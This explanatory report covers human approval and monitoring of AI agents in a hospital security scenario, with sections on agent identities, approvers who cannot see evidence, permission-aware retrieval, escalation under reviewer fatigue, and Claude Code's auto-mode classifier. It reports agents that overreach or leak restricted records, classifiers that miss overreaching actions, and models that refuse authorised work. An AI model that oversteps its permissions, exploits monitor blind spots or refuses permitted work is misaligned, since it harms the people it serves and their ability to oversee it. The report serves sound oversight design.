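An AI system needs permissions to read data and carry out approved actions. It can use the permissions of the person who switched it on, or have a separate identity with its own.

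Microsoft is moving the Conditional Access agent in Entra, which suggests changes to sign-in policies, from running as a particular user to running under its own agent identity. New installations get an agent identity by default. Customers with older installations can switch to one, but cannot switch back.

Borrowed permissions cause practical problems. Microsoft warns customers not to set up the agent from an account whose role is active only for limited periods, because the agent fails when it runs without the necessary permissions. Customers who follow good practice by keeping powerful roles switched off may therefore break the agent. If the hospital's AI ran as David, the log could also name him as the proposer of an isolation he had never heard of. A constraint against approving one's own proposals would then stop him from approving any of the AI's recommendations.

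Giving the AI a separate identity fixes the log but can weaken the separation between requester and approver. If the AI counts as the proposer, it always differs from the human approver, so the constraint (propose, approve, ≠) is met even when the same person requests and approves the action. GitHub had to close this gap with its rule about requesters. The record therefore needs to identify at least the person who asked for the action (if there was one), the AI that prepared it, and the person who approved it.

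Microsoft also offers a preview feature that sends the agent's suggestions for approval to ServiceNow, a separate product that many organisations use to manage technical changes. Once someone approves a change there, the agent can carry it out automatically. The customer then has to control who may approve changes in ServiceNow as carefully as who holds the administrator roles in Entra. Otherwise, someone without the right to change a sign-in policy might be able to make the agent change it.

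There is no settled standard for keeping the requester, the AI and the approver separate. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out plans for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They asked the public how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions, and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

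NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the center has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback ("SI" in the project's title stands for "Super Intelligence", meaning AI). NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the people who wrote the concept paper, draws on the same comments. It reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This would supply two of the three entries that the hospital needs. The post also warns that frequent approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, so even a perfect record of who approved an action may be weak evidence that anyone examined it.

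### Whether a second person catches more mistakes

Requiring two approvers can reduce the number of wrong recommendations that get through. Suppose David rejects 70 of every 100 wrong recommendations and approves the other 30. If Farah is just as good and her mistakes are independent of his, she will catch 21 of those 30, and only 9 will get through.

But their mistakes are probably related. If David approved a wrong isolation because the screen didn't show what the computer was for, Farah could make the same mistake, because she sees the same screen. She might catch only 3 of the 30 and let the other 27 through. Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that separation prevents major errors unless people collude, since two honest people can miss the same thing.

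Experiments with automated systems give reason to doubt that a second person catches more errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automated aid didn't mention, and to follow its wrong instructions even though other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. These results may not apply to two approvers who decide separately, because the crew members worked together.

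Hospitals have long used double checks on medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed thirteen studies and found too little good evidence that a second check reduces errors. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports observations of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a second nurse to check most doses, and the nurses nearly always complied. But the checks were rarely independent, because the first nurse usually shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose to expect. The required double checks were not associated with fewer errors than a single nurse's check. When a second check was optional, errors were less common if nurses chose to do one.

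Truly independent checks were too rare in that study to show whether they work. Still, the results suggest that if an organisation wants a second approval, Farah should not see David's decision or comments until she has made her own decision. Ideally, she would also have different knowledge from David, for example of the wards instead of the network. In the telecommunications company's access review, for instance, the manager could have told the system administrator that two employees had left.

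Requiring a second approver also takes time and makes the night shift harder to staff, so it makes sense to do so only for a few serious actions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

### An AI whose approval counts

The other possible substitute for an independent approver is a second AI system. GitHub's Copilot has offered automatic code reviews for some time, but by default it leaves comments that do not count as approvals. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced an option to count Copilot's approval toward the required number. Administrators can enable it for a whole organisation or a single repository, unless the organisation's enterprise keeps it off. Repository administrators can also limit it to particular files. If someone adds new code after Copilot has approved, the approval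 lapses, as a colleague's would.

The effect depends on how many approvals a repository requires:

| Approvals required | Other people who must approve, option off | Other people who must approve, option on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

When only one approval is required, a developer can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without anyone else looking at it. The same could happen with code that Copilot wrote. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot's reviewer can now fully review pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, and the limits GitHub describes for the new option concern repositories and files, not who wrote the code. If the approval counts for these pull requests too, Priya could ask Copilot to write her change to the isolation list, have Copilot approve it, and merge it herself. She would be the only person involved, even though the rule against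 counting her own approval would still apply.

An AI reviewer has advantages over a human one. According to GitHub, Copilot's review usually takes less than thirty seconds, and it can now cover pull requests of more than 300 files, which few colleagues would read closely. It doesn't get tired, and it may well catch coding errors that a hurried colleague would miss. Copilot's reviewer already reviews Copilot cloud agent's work by default before the agent finishes a pull request.

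The second opinion may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. The study did not test code review, and today's models are much stronger, but it gives a reason not to treat two AI systems as separate checks until someone has measured how often they miss the same errors. An AI reviewer may also lack the same local information as the AI that wrote the code. For example, neither can account for the vaccine fridges if the repository doesn't mention them.

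GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers in a guide that Copilot does not replace human review and that pull requests must still go through the existing approval process. A sensible compromise is to let Copilot's approval count for files where a mistake does little harm, such as documentation, and to require approval from a person other than the requester for everything else. Administrators should not let Copilot's approval count for files that list a program's outside components, because Copilot does not review some of them. At the hospital, Copilot could approve a spelling correction in the staff manual, but a change to the list of computers that the AI may isolate without asking would still need a colleague's approval.

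## When the approver is not allowed to see the evidence

An AI system that looks for security threats works best when it can read many kinds of records, but most approvers should be able to read only a few. Suppose the hospital's AI detects that a pharmacist's computer copied 4,000 patient records overnight. It also finds a personnel file showing that the hospital is investigating the pharmacist for theft, and recommends isolating the computer. David is allowed to view and approve device recommendations but not to open personnel files.

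If the recommendation mentions the investigation, David, the approver, learns something the hospital wanted to keep from him. If it doesn't, he sees only a large copying job, which could be routine. He may then reject a correct recommendation or approve it on trust.

Zhao and Lin (2026) note in *DEPUTYBENCH* that AI agents in companies typically have far broader access than any one person they work for. They describe the result as a modern form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of many people uses it for someone who lacks it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, as when David opens the next request in his queue.

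An ordinary role table doesn't catch the mismatch, because David's permission to view device recommendations says nothing about the records behind them. If a recommendation x rests on a set of records E, an approver who can check all the evidence needs two things in their session s:

- (approve, class of x) ∈ permissions(s)
- (read, class of e) ∈ permissions(s), for every record e in E

David meets the first condition but not the second.

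### Defender alerts behind an Entra suggestion

The Conditional Access agent in Microsoft Entra bases some of its suggested sign-in policies on threats that Microsoft Defender has found. According to *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), such a suggestion includes a section that explains what Defender contributed. Security Administrators can open the related alerts and incidents from that section. People without a Security Administrator's permissions can still review the suggestion and act on it.

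An administrator without access to the alerts can judge part of the case, such as whether the new policy would lock out a group of staff. But they have only the agent's explanation for judging whether the alert was a false alarm.

The agent also makes suggestions based on Intune, Microsoft's product for managing devices. Microsoft states that to produce these, the agent needs the Global Reader role as well as the Conditional Access Administrator role, or it can run as a Global Administrator. A Conditional Access Administrator can therefore act on the agent's suggestions without being able to read everything the agent must read to produce them.

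The explanation can also reach people outside Entra. If a customer has the agent send its suggestions to ServiceNow, each change request includes the affected users or groups and the rationale. If the rationale mentions a Defender alert, the customer has to control who can read the request as well as who can approve it.

### Four designs and their costs

An organisation can handle the mismatch in at least four ways:

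| Design | What David sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the recommendation | Nothing | The computer stays connected unless someone else acts |
| Redact the evidence | The recommendation, the device log and a note that something is missing | He can't tell how much the missing part matters |
| Send it to someone who may see everything | Nothing, because a colleague decides | Delay, and few people qualify |
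| Show a summary without the source | The recommendation and the AI's account of the personnel file | The summary may leak the file, and he can't check it |

Hiding the recommendation protects the file, but it is dangerous if no other approver is on duty, because David's queue would look empty while the copying continued.

The interface needs to note when evidence has been redacted, or David may assume that the device log is all the evidence. However, a note that reads "personnel record withheld" reveals that a relevant personnel record exists. "Some evidence withheld" reveals less, but it also gives him less reason to ask the right colleague.

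For serious actions, the best choice is to send the case to someone who can see all the evidence, if such a person is available. The hospital can check the rota for this in advance, as it does for double approvals. Giving David access to personnel files would also solve the staffing problem, but it would let him read files that have nothing to do with his work. Another option is to split the question, so that a personnel manager confirms that the file supports isolation and David judges what isolation would do to the pharmacy.

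Entra, for example, shows a summary of Defender alerts without requiring access to the source. This approach is reasonable if the approver can judge most of the case from other evidence and can easily reverse the action. It is a poor choice if the restricted record is the main reason for acting.

Whichever design the hospital chooses, it should record what it withheld. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, would log each search, who or what made it, which sources it used, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting access. Oscar, the auditor, could then tell what David had been able to see. The log needs protection too, because it shows that the file exists.

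### Where the permission check can sit

The software can check permissions before the AI reads anything, after it has written the recommendation, or through the model itself.

A check before retrieval works like this:

1. The software establishes who will approve the recommendation and what their roles allow.
2. The AI searches for records about the pharmacist's computer.
3. The database returns only the records that David may read.
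4. The AI writes its recommendation from those records.

The model never receives the personnel file, so it can't quote or summarise it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect systems that retrieve documents for a language model, reports a test in which leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when a database checked permissions for each row.

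The authorisation check has to cover every route to a record. For example, the AI might follow links from a computer to its user, and then to the user's personnel file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks authorisation at each link. A single document can also contain both permitted and forbidden facts. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a finer check that filters individual items and verifies permissions again just before the text reaches the model.

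These checks depend on accurate labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* notes that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are wrong. If someone files the investigation under "pharmacy equipment", the database will return it to users who should not see it.

The software also has to know who the approver will be, but the hospital's AI often starts work before anyone opens the queue. If several people might take the request, the AI can safely use only what all of them may read:

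usable records = ⋂ readable(u), taken over every possible approver u

Adding another possible approver can shrink this set but never enlarge it. With too little evidence, the AI may miss the theft. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar argue that simple filtering by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy, and propose that language models apply the access rules themselves.

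With a check after generation, the AI reads everything and writes its recommendation, and a filter then removes whatever David is not allowed to know. The recommendation is better informed, but the filter has to recognise restricted facts however they are worded. Filters that rely on meaning can miss a lot. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test in which a filter for confidential company information caught only 74% of what it should have when queries did not name the project.

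The third option is to give the model the personnel file and instruct it not to reveal the contents to David, or to train the model to follow such rules. This can handle rules that are hard to write into a database, such as "only if the patient has consented". But because the model has read the file, only its compliance keeps the contents out of the text.

### How a summary reveals a record it does not quote

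Suppose the AI writes, "Isolate this computer before Friday, when the user's access ends." David can work out that the pharmacist is leaving, even though the sentence doesn't mention a personnel file. A filter that looks for names, case numbers or copied sentences would let it through.

Removing the whole explanation may not help, because the recommendation itself can reveal the restricted information. If two pharmacists' computers copied the same number of records and the AI recommends isolating only one of them, the approver may suspect that the AI has other information about that pharmacist.

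Users can also combine permitted records to infer a forbidden one. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is not allowed to see salaries but can estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked. A check before retrieval would not prevent this, because the user is allowed to read both columns. Standard RBAC has no rule for such inferences, and the paper leaves them out of its tests.

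### How well older models followed role permissions

Several studies have tested whether language models can apply role permissions themselves. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on invented organisations with twenty roles each, then tested them on 1,000 requests per dataset, half of them unauthorised. The most accurate model on each of two kinds of data was right about 90% of the time, but these models still granted 19% and 25% of unauthorised requests. The models almost always refused requests from roles that did not exist in the organisation, but did worse with real employees who asked for something outside their role, which is David's situation. The study did not test models that retrieve documents, or changes to roles after training.

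Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, used systems that turn a question into a database query. They gave each database four roles with different access to tables and columns, and compared three methods. One model could decide and write the query in a single step, a second model could check the query against the policy, or the researchers could train a model to follow permissions. The second model usually helped, but not with the longest policies. These are the rates at which each method wrongly permitted queries:

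| Policy length | One model decides | Second model checks | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Medium | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Long | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

The long policies averaged about 22,700 characters. A large organisation with thousands of roles could easily have longer ones.

Klisura and colleagues also used OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of invented workplace requests where the model must grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. They scored GPT-4o-mini using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed answers. The model's average F1 across the three answers was 0.29 on the easy requests and 0.20 on the hard ones. A second checking step raised these scores only to 0.38 and 0.25.

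Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, came closest to the approver's problem. They gave two small models hospital documents that mixed permitted and restricted facts, then measured how often the answers disclosed something beyond the user's permission level:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
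| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method, which learns how a model's internal activity differs between permission levels and shifts it towards the right level while the model writes. The results are impressive, but they come from one dataset with clearly defined permission levels. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and see the method as strengthening existing access controls rather than replacing them.

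### Newer models and enforcement outside the model

All of these results concern models that are now well behind the best, and some of the 2026 studies also used older models. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on workplace tasks and found confidentiality violations in between 15.8% of cases (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3), both older models. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

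In tests by Fei and colleagues, GPT-5 violated role permissions in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of cases on three increasingly difficult sets of database questions. They also removed forbidden columns from the database description given to the model. With this change, GPT-5-mini's violations on one set rose from 12.7% to 26.8%, mostly because it answered from the permitted columns when it should have refused. In the hospital, an AI that isn't told its search was limited could likewise write a recommendation that looks complete, so the software should show David that the search was limited.

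Zhao and Lin tested current models on 100 main tasks. Each task has two versions with the same request, but company records show that the request is authorised in one and not in the other. To pass, an agent must complete the authorised version and avoid any violation in the unauthorised one. Opening a protected record without authorisation counts as a violation, even if the agent then refuses the request.

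| Model | Passed both versions | Violated only by reading | Refused or deferred authorised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 39.5% |

Across all eleven model configurations, 78.3% of violations came from reading a protected record too early, and 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had enough evidence. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to make the tasks harder, so the pass rates do not measure how agents perform in ordinary office work.

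The researchers also wrote a separate set of tasks without adjusting it to the results. Twelve of these tasks involved protected records, and four models passed them between 31% and 86% of the time. When the researchers added a checklist of the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether they were met, all four models passed at least 97% of the time. Current models can evidently apply permission rules very well if they are told which rules matter.

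This makes instructions to the model worth having, but there is still a case for a check outside it. Whoever writes the checklist has to know the conditions. If a condition is as simple as "device approvers may not read personnel files", that person can also add it to the database, which will apply it however the model interprets the request. The model's judgment is more useful for rules about consent or purpose that a database can't easily express. Zhao and Lin also treat the model's judgment as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

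The hospital could first give the AI only the records David is allowed to read. If the copying alone justifies isolation, David receives a recommendation that the personnel file could not have influenced. If it doesn't, the AI can review the case again with wider access and send any recommendation to the head of security, who is allowed to open the file. The second review takes longer, so the hospital needs someone with that access on call at night.

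## Deciding which recommendations need a person

Each recommendation that the hospital's AI sends to David or Emma uses some of their time and attention, so the hospital needs a rule for when to ask them. The software can do one of three things with an action that the AI proposes:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Hospital example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it automatically | A mistake would do little harm | Virus scan | Nobody notices a mistake |
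| Block it | The hospital would never accept it from an AI | Deleting backups | The hospital needed the action after all |
| Escalate it | A mistake could do harm, and a person can judge the case | Isolating a ward computer | The approver is slow, tired or wrong |

Blocking works best when doing nothing is safe or the AI can find another way. A coding agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder can often finish its task without deleting it. But if the hospital's software blocks a correct isolation, the intruder stays connected, so the software should escalate doubtful isolations to a person instead of blocking them.

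### A rule based on expected harm

The simplest rule compares the expected harm with the cost of asking someone:

escalate if p × H > c

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, H is the cost of the harm, and c is the cost of a review. If wrongly isolating a ward computer costs the hospital £2,000 and a review takes £10 of David's time, the hospital should ask David whenever the chance that the isolation is wrong exceeds 0.5%. For an office laptop, where a wrong isolation costs only £100, the threshold is 10%. For urgent actions, c should also include the damage an intruder can do while the request waits.

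This rule assumes that David catches every wrong recommendation. If he catches only a share r of them, a review is worthwhile when r × p × H > c. If r is 20%, the threshold for the ward computer rises to 2.5%.

When a missed danger would do great harm, the rule is to ask a person about almost everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing software or deleting files. The penalty was 1 for escalating a safe action and 50 for automatically running an action that should never run. With those penalties, a 2% chance that an action should never run is enough to justify a review. The scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones poorly, so escalating nearly all of them gave the lowest total penalty. But this calculation ignores the effect of hundreds of requests on the reviewer.

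### What changes when the reviewer tires

Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse. On review number l, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Each review beyond C lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%.

Suppose David has a capacity of 50 and receives 100 recommendations in a shift. Ten are wrong, and they arrive evenly spaced, at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100:

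| Position of the wrong recommendation | Chance that David catches it |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 100% each |
| 60 | 80% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 80 | 40% |
| 90 | 20% |
| 100 | 20% |

On average he catches 5 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 7.2 of the ten.

Now suppose a filter picks the 50 recommendations that look safest and runs them automatically. One of them is wrong, and nobody catches it. David reviews only the other 50, which is within his capacity, and catches all nine remaining errors. The hospital stops more errors this way than it did by reviewing all 100 recommendations.

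The filter has to be good for this to work. If it lets three wrong recommendations through, David can catch at most seven, which is slightly worse than reviewing everything. The hospital could also share the work between two people:

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations caught, out of ten |
|---|---|
| David reviews all 100 | 7.2 |
| A good filter runs 50, David reviews 50 | 9 |
| The software runs 50 at random, David reviews 50 | 5 on average |
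| David and Farah review 50 each | 10 |

A second approver does best in this model but costs another salary. The filter does better than reviewing everything only because David gets tired. If he didn't, he would catch all ten by himself.

The simple rule goes wrong because it treats each recommendation separately. Once David is past his capacity, each extra request makes him two percentage points less likely to catch each later error, until his catch rate reaches its floor. If one wrong isolation of a ward computer is still to come, an extra request adds an expected cost of 0.02 × £2,000 = £40, four times the £10 of David's time that the rule counts.

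Turan ran the same model on the 125 actions and varied the share that the software escalated. With little escalation, many dangerous actions ran automatically. With too much, the simulated reviewer became overloaded and approved them. The best rate was in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
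|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The actions were also deliberately difficult. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or as actions that should never run, a far higher share than in most people's work.

Those labels are debatable too. Turan had an AI label the same actions in three personas, including a cautious reviewer and a pragmatic one. The cautious persona labeled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. The simulation is a good reason to doubt that more escalation is always safer, but the hospital can't use it to choose an escalation rate. To do that, it would have to measure how its own approvers' accuracy changes over a shift.

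### Lists, tiers and thresholds

The simplest method in use is a fixed list of action types, like the hospital's. Staff can easily understand it, and Oscar can check whether the software followed it. But the list ignores circumstances, so the same rule applies to isolating a spare laptop and isolating a computer in intensive care.

The software also has to recognise when an action needs approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require approval for every command that starts with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that this rule misses pushes that the agent writes in a slightly different form.

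Lists can also become too permissive because people add exceptions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Another method sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Reading and searching files needs no check because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, need a check before they run.

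Whether an action is reversible can depend on the situation. A command that discards unsaved changes is harmless if there are none, so Claude Code checks for them before running it. In the hospital, David can quickly reconnect a wrongly disconnected computer, but only after someone has noticed the mistake.

In a third method, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea back to 1970. A stricter confidence threshold means fewer automatic mistakes but more work for people. However, the AI's confidence doesn't show whether a person would do any better. If neither the AI nor David knows what a computer is for, asking David takes time without improving the decision.

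### Learning who should decide

"Learning to defer" is a family of methods that estimate how likely both the AI and the person are to be right. With several approvers, the basic rule is:

- Let the AI decide if P(AI is right) > P(approver j is right) for every approver j.
- Otherwise, ask the approver who is most likely to be right.

If one approver is better than everyone else, this rule sends that person every case. Alves and colleagues therefore limit how many cases each person receives. They also assign different costs to different mistakes, since missing a fraud may be worse than a false alarm. Their system estimates the right answer to each case and each expert's chance of getting it wrong, then assigns all the cases to minimise the expected cost within everyone's limit. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average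 compared with other methods.

A fixed limit doesn't account for the fact that a person's fortieth decision may be worse than their first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to also consider how many cases the person has handled. It can save the person for hard cases and rely more on the AI as the person tires. The system was more accurate than four earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases the AI handled.

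These experts were simulated too. On one set, their accuracy started at 70% to 90%, rose briefly, and eventually fell to between 40% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody recovers during a session, which leaves out the effect of breaks.

The number of requests already waiting also matters. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for keeping cases waiting, so the penalty for asking a person rises when they are busy. This would suit the hospital, where David may reach an urgent isolation too late if thirty requests are ahead of it. The system in that study receives feedback on whether it was right only when a person reviews a case. The hospital's AI would have a similar problem, because it may never receive feedback on an action it wrongly runs automatically.

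*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods that account for workload limits learn from data collected in advance. A bank with years of fraud cases may have enough data, but a hospital team of four probably doesn't and would do better with simple tiers that it can explain and adjust.

Software can also try to predict what a particular user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. They then had a language model predict each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only 25.9%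 of requests, so people would still have to decide the rest.

A model can correctly predict that a person would approve something even when approving it is a mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A model that learned from David's past approvals would learn to repeat his mistakes. Predicting approvals makes sense for personal preferences, such as whether an assistant may share a calendar, but not for judging whether a computer is infected.

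### Claude Code's auto mode

A second AI can also screen actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or their organisation has written. These can allow an action, block it, or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any command.
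2. It automatically runs actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a separate AI model, the classifier, which allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It allows routine actions, such as installing software the project already lists as required.

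The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of commands, so it sometimes lacks useful facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

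The classifier's own rules have four levels, which Anthropic ranks as follows:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action even if the user asked for it |
| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or an explicit request applies |
| Exception | Permits an action that a soft denial would block |
| Explicit request | Permits an action despite a soft denial if the user asked for exactly that action |

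Force-pushing, which can overwrite other people's work in a shared repository, is a soft denial. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard denial covers sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The classifier works in two stages to avoid blocking too much. A quick yes-or-no check flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons carefully about only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

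| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying, but it lets more overreaching actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total during a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the total. If Claude Code is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with other work.

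At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks through false alarms alone. Reaching either limit in a normal session therefore suggests that something is wrong. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something it shouldn't, or the classifier may lack information about which systems the organisation trusts. Anthropic considers missing information the usual reason.

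For the hospital's isolations, a single block should send the case to David, because the intruder could keep working while the system waited for three. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's own test.

### Approving a plan or each step

Organisations can also reduce approval requests by asking people to approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes, but it normally can't edit anything until the user accepts the plan. The user then chooses between letting auto mode handle the steps and approving each edit.

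Reviewing a plan catches different mistakes than reviewing each step. If Priya's coding agent had first shown a plan for her change to the isolation list, a colleague might have thought of the vaccine fridges before the agent wrote any code. Someone who approves the edits one at a time may never question her definition of an unused computer. But a plan to "delete old test files" can be sensible even when the command that carries it out names the wrong folder.

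Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, since plans are rarer and more interesting to read than routine commands, but the difference in rejection rates alone doesn't prove it.

One reason is that rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a permission request. In Claude Code, the user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change. They may have found a dangerous mistake, or may just want a different layout. Plans also involve many choices on which people can reasonably disagree, while most permission requests are probably for safe commands that should be approved.

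The same figures could even occur if users caught errors more reliably in commands than in plans. Suppose 3 of every 100 commands are harmful and 60 of every 100 plans need changes. Users who rejected only the three harmful commands would reject 3% of commands and catch every harmful one. If the same users rejected 39 of the 60 flawed plans, they would miss 21. To find out which kind of review works better, researchers would have to put known mistakes into both plans and individual steps and compare the share that people catch in each.

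Plan approval also complicates the hospital's roles. After the infected attachment arrives, the AI might propose a single plan to isolate the ward's computer and delete sixty emails, which neither David nor Emma could approve alone. The software could show both of them the whole plan, if they are allowed to see the evidence, and ask each to approve their own part. It should request approval again before any step that is hard to undo or that wasn't in the plan.

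## What the approval screen shows and what a click authorises

When the hospital's AI proposes isolating the ward's computer, David could receive a one-line prompt: "Isolate WARD4-PC2? Approve / Reject". Some software supplies little more than this. Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service from the cloud provider AWS for building AI agents. Its built-in confirmation step passes on only the name of the function the agent would run and the values it would use. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the customer's own application has to present these to the user as a yes-or-no question.

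### A complete request

David can answer the one-line prompt, but he has no basis for saying no. Suppose the software sends him this request at 23:14 instead:

| What David needs to know | What the request tells him |
|---|---|
| What exactly will change? | WARD4-PC2 will lose all network access except a link to the security team. |
| Who will it affect? | Three nurses and 22 patients on Ward 4. No other computer on the ward can open medication records. The next medication round is at midnight. |
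| Why does the AI propose it? | A user opened an email attachment at 22:58. Since 23:01 the computer has contacted an unfamiliar server 14 times. |
| Where does this come from? | Email log, network log and equipment list (last updated in June). Nobody has analysed the attachment yet. |
| How sure is the AI? | Fairly sure. Of its last 50 recommendations of this kind, 41 were right. |
| What happens if nobody acts? | An intruder could reach the medication server through this computer. |
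| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in about five minutes, but the ward will have no medication records until then. |

The one-line prompt covers only part of the first row. With the full request, David can see that immediate isolation would leave the nurses without records just before the midnight round. He could phone the ward, wait while someone prints the medication charts, and approve the isolation five minutes later.

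To do this, he needs time and more than two buttons. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* asks whether a reviewer can pause the process, request more information or refer the case to a colleague, as well as reject it. David might also want to propose a milder action, such as blocking the unfamiliar server but leaving the computer connected.

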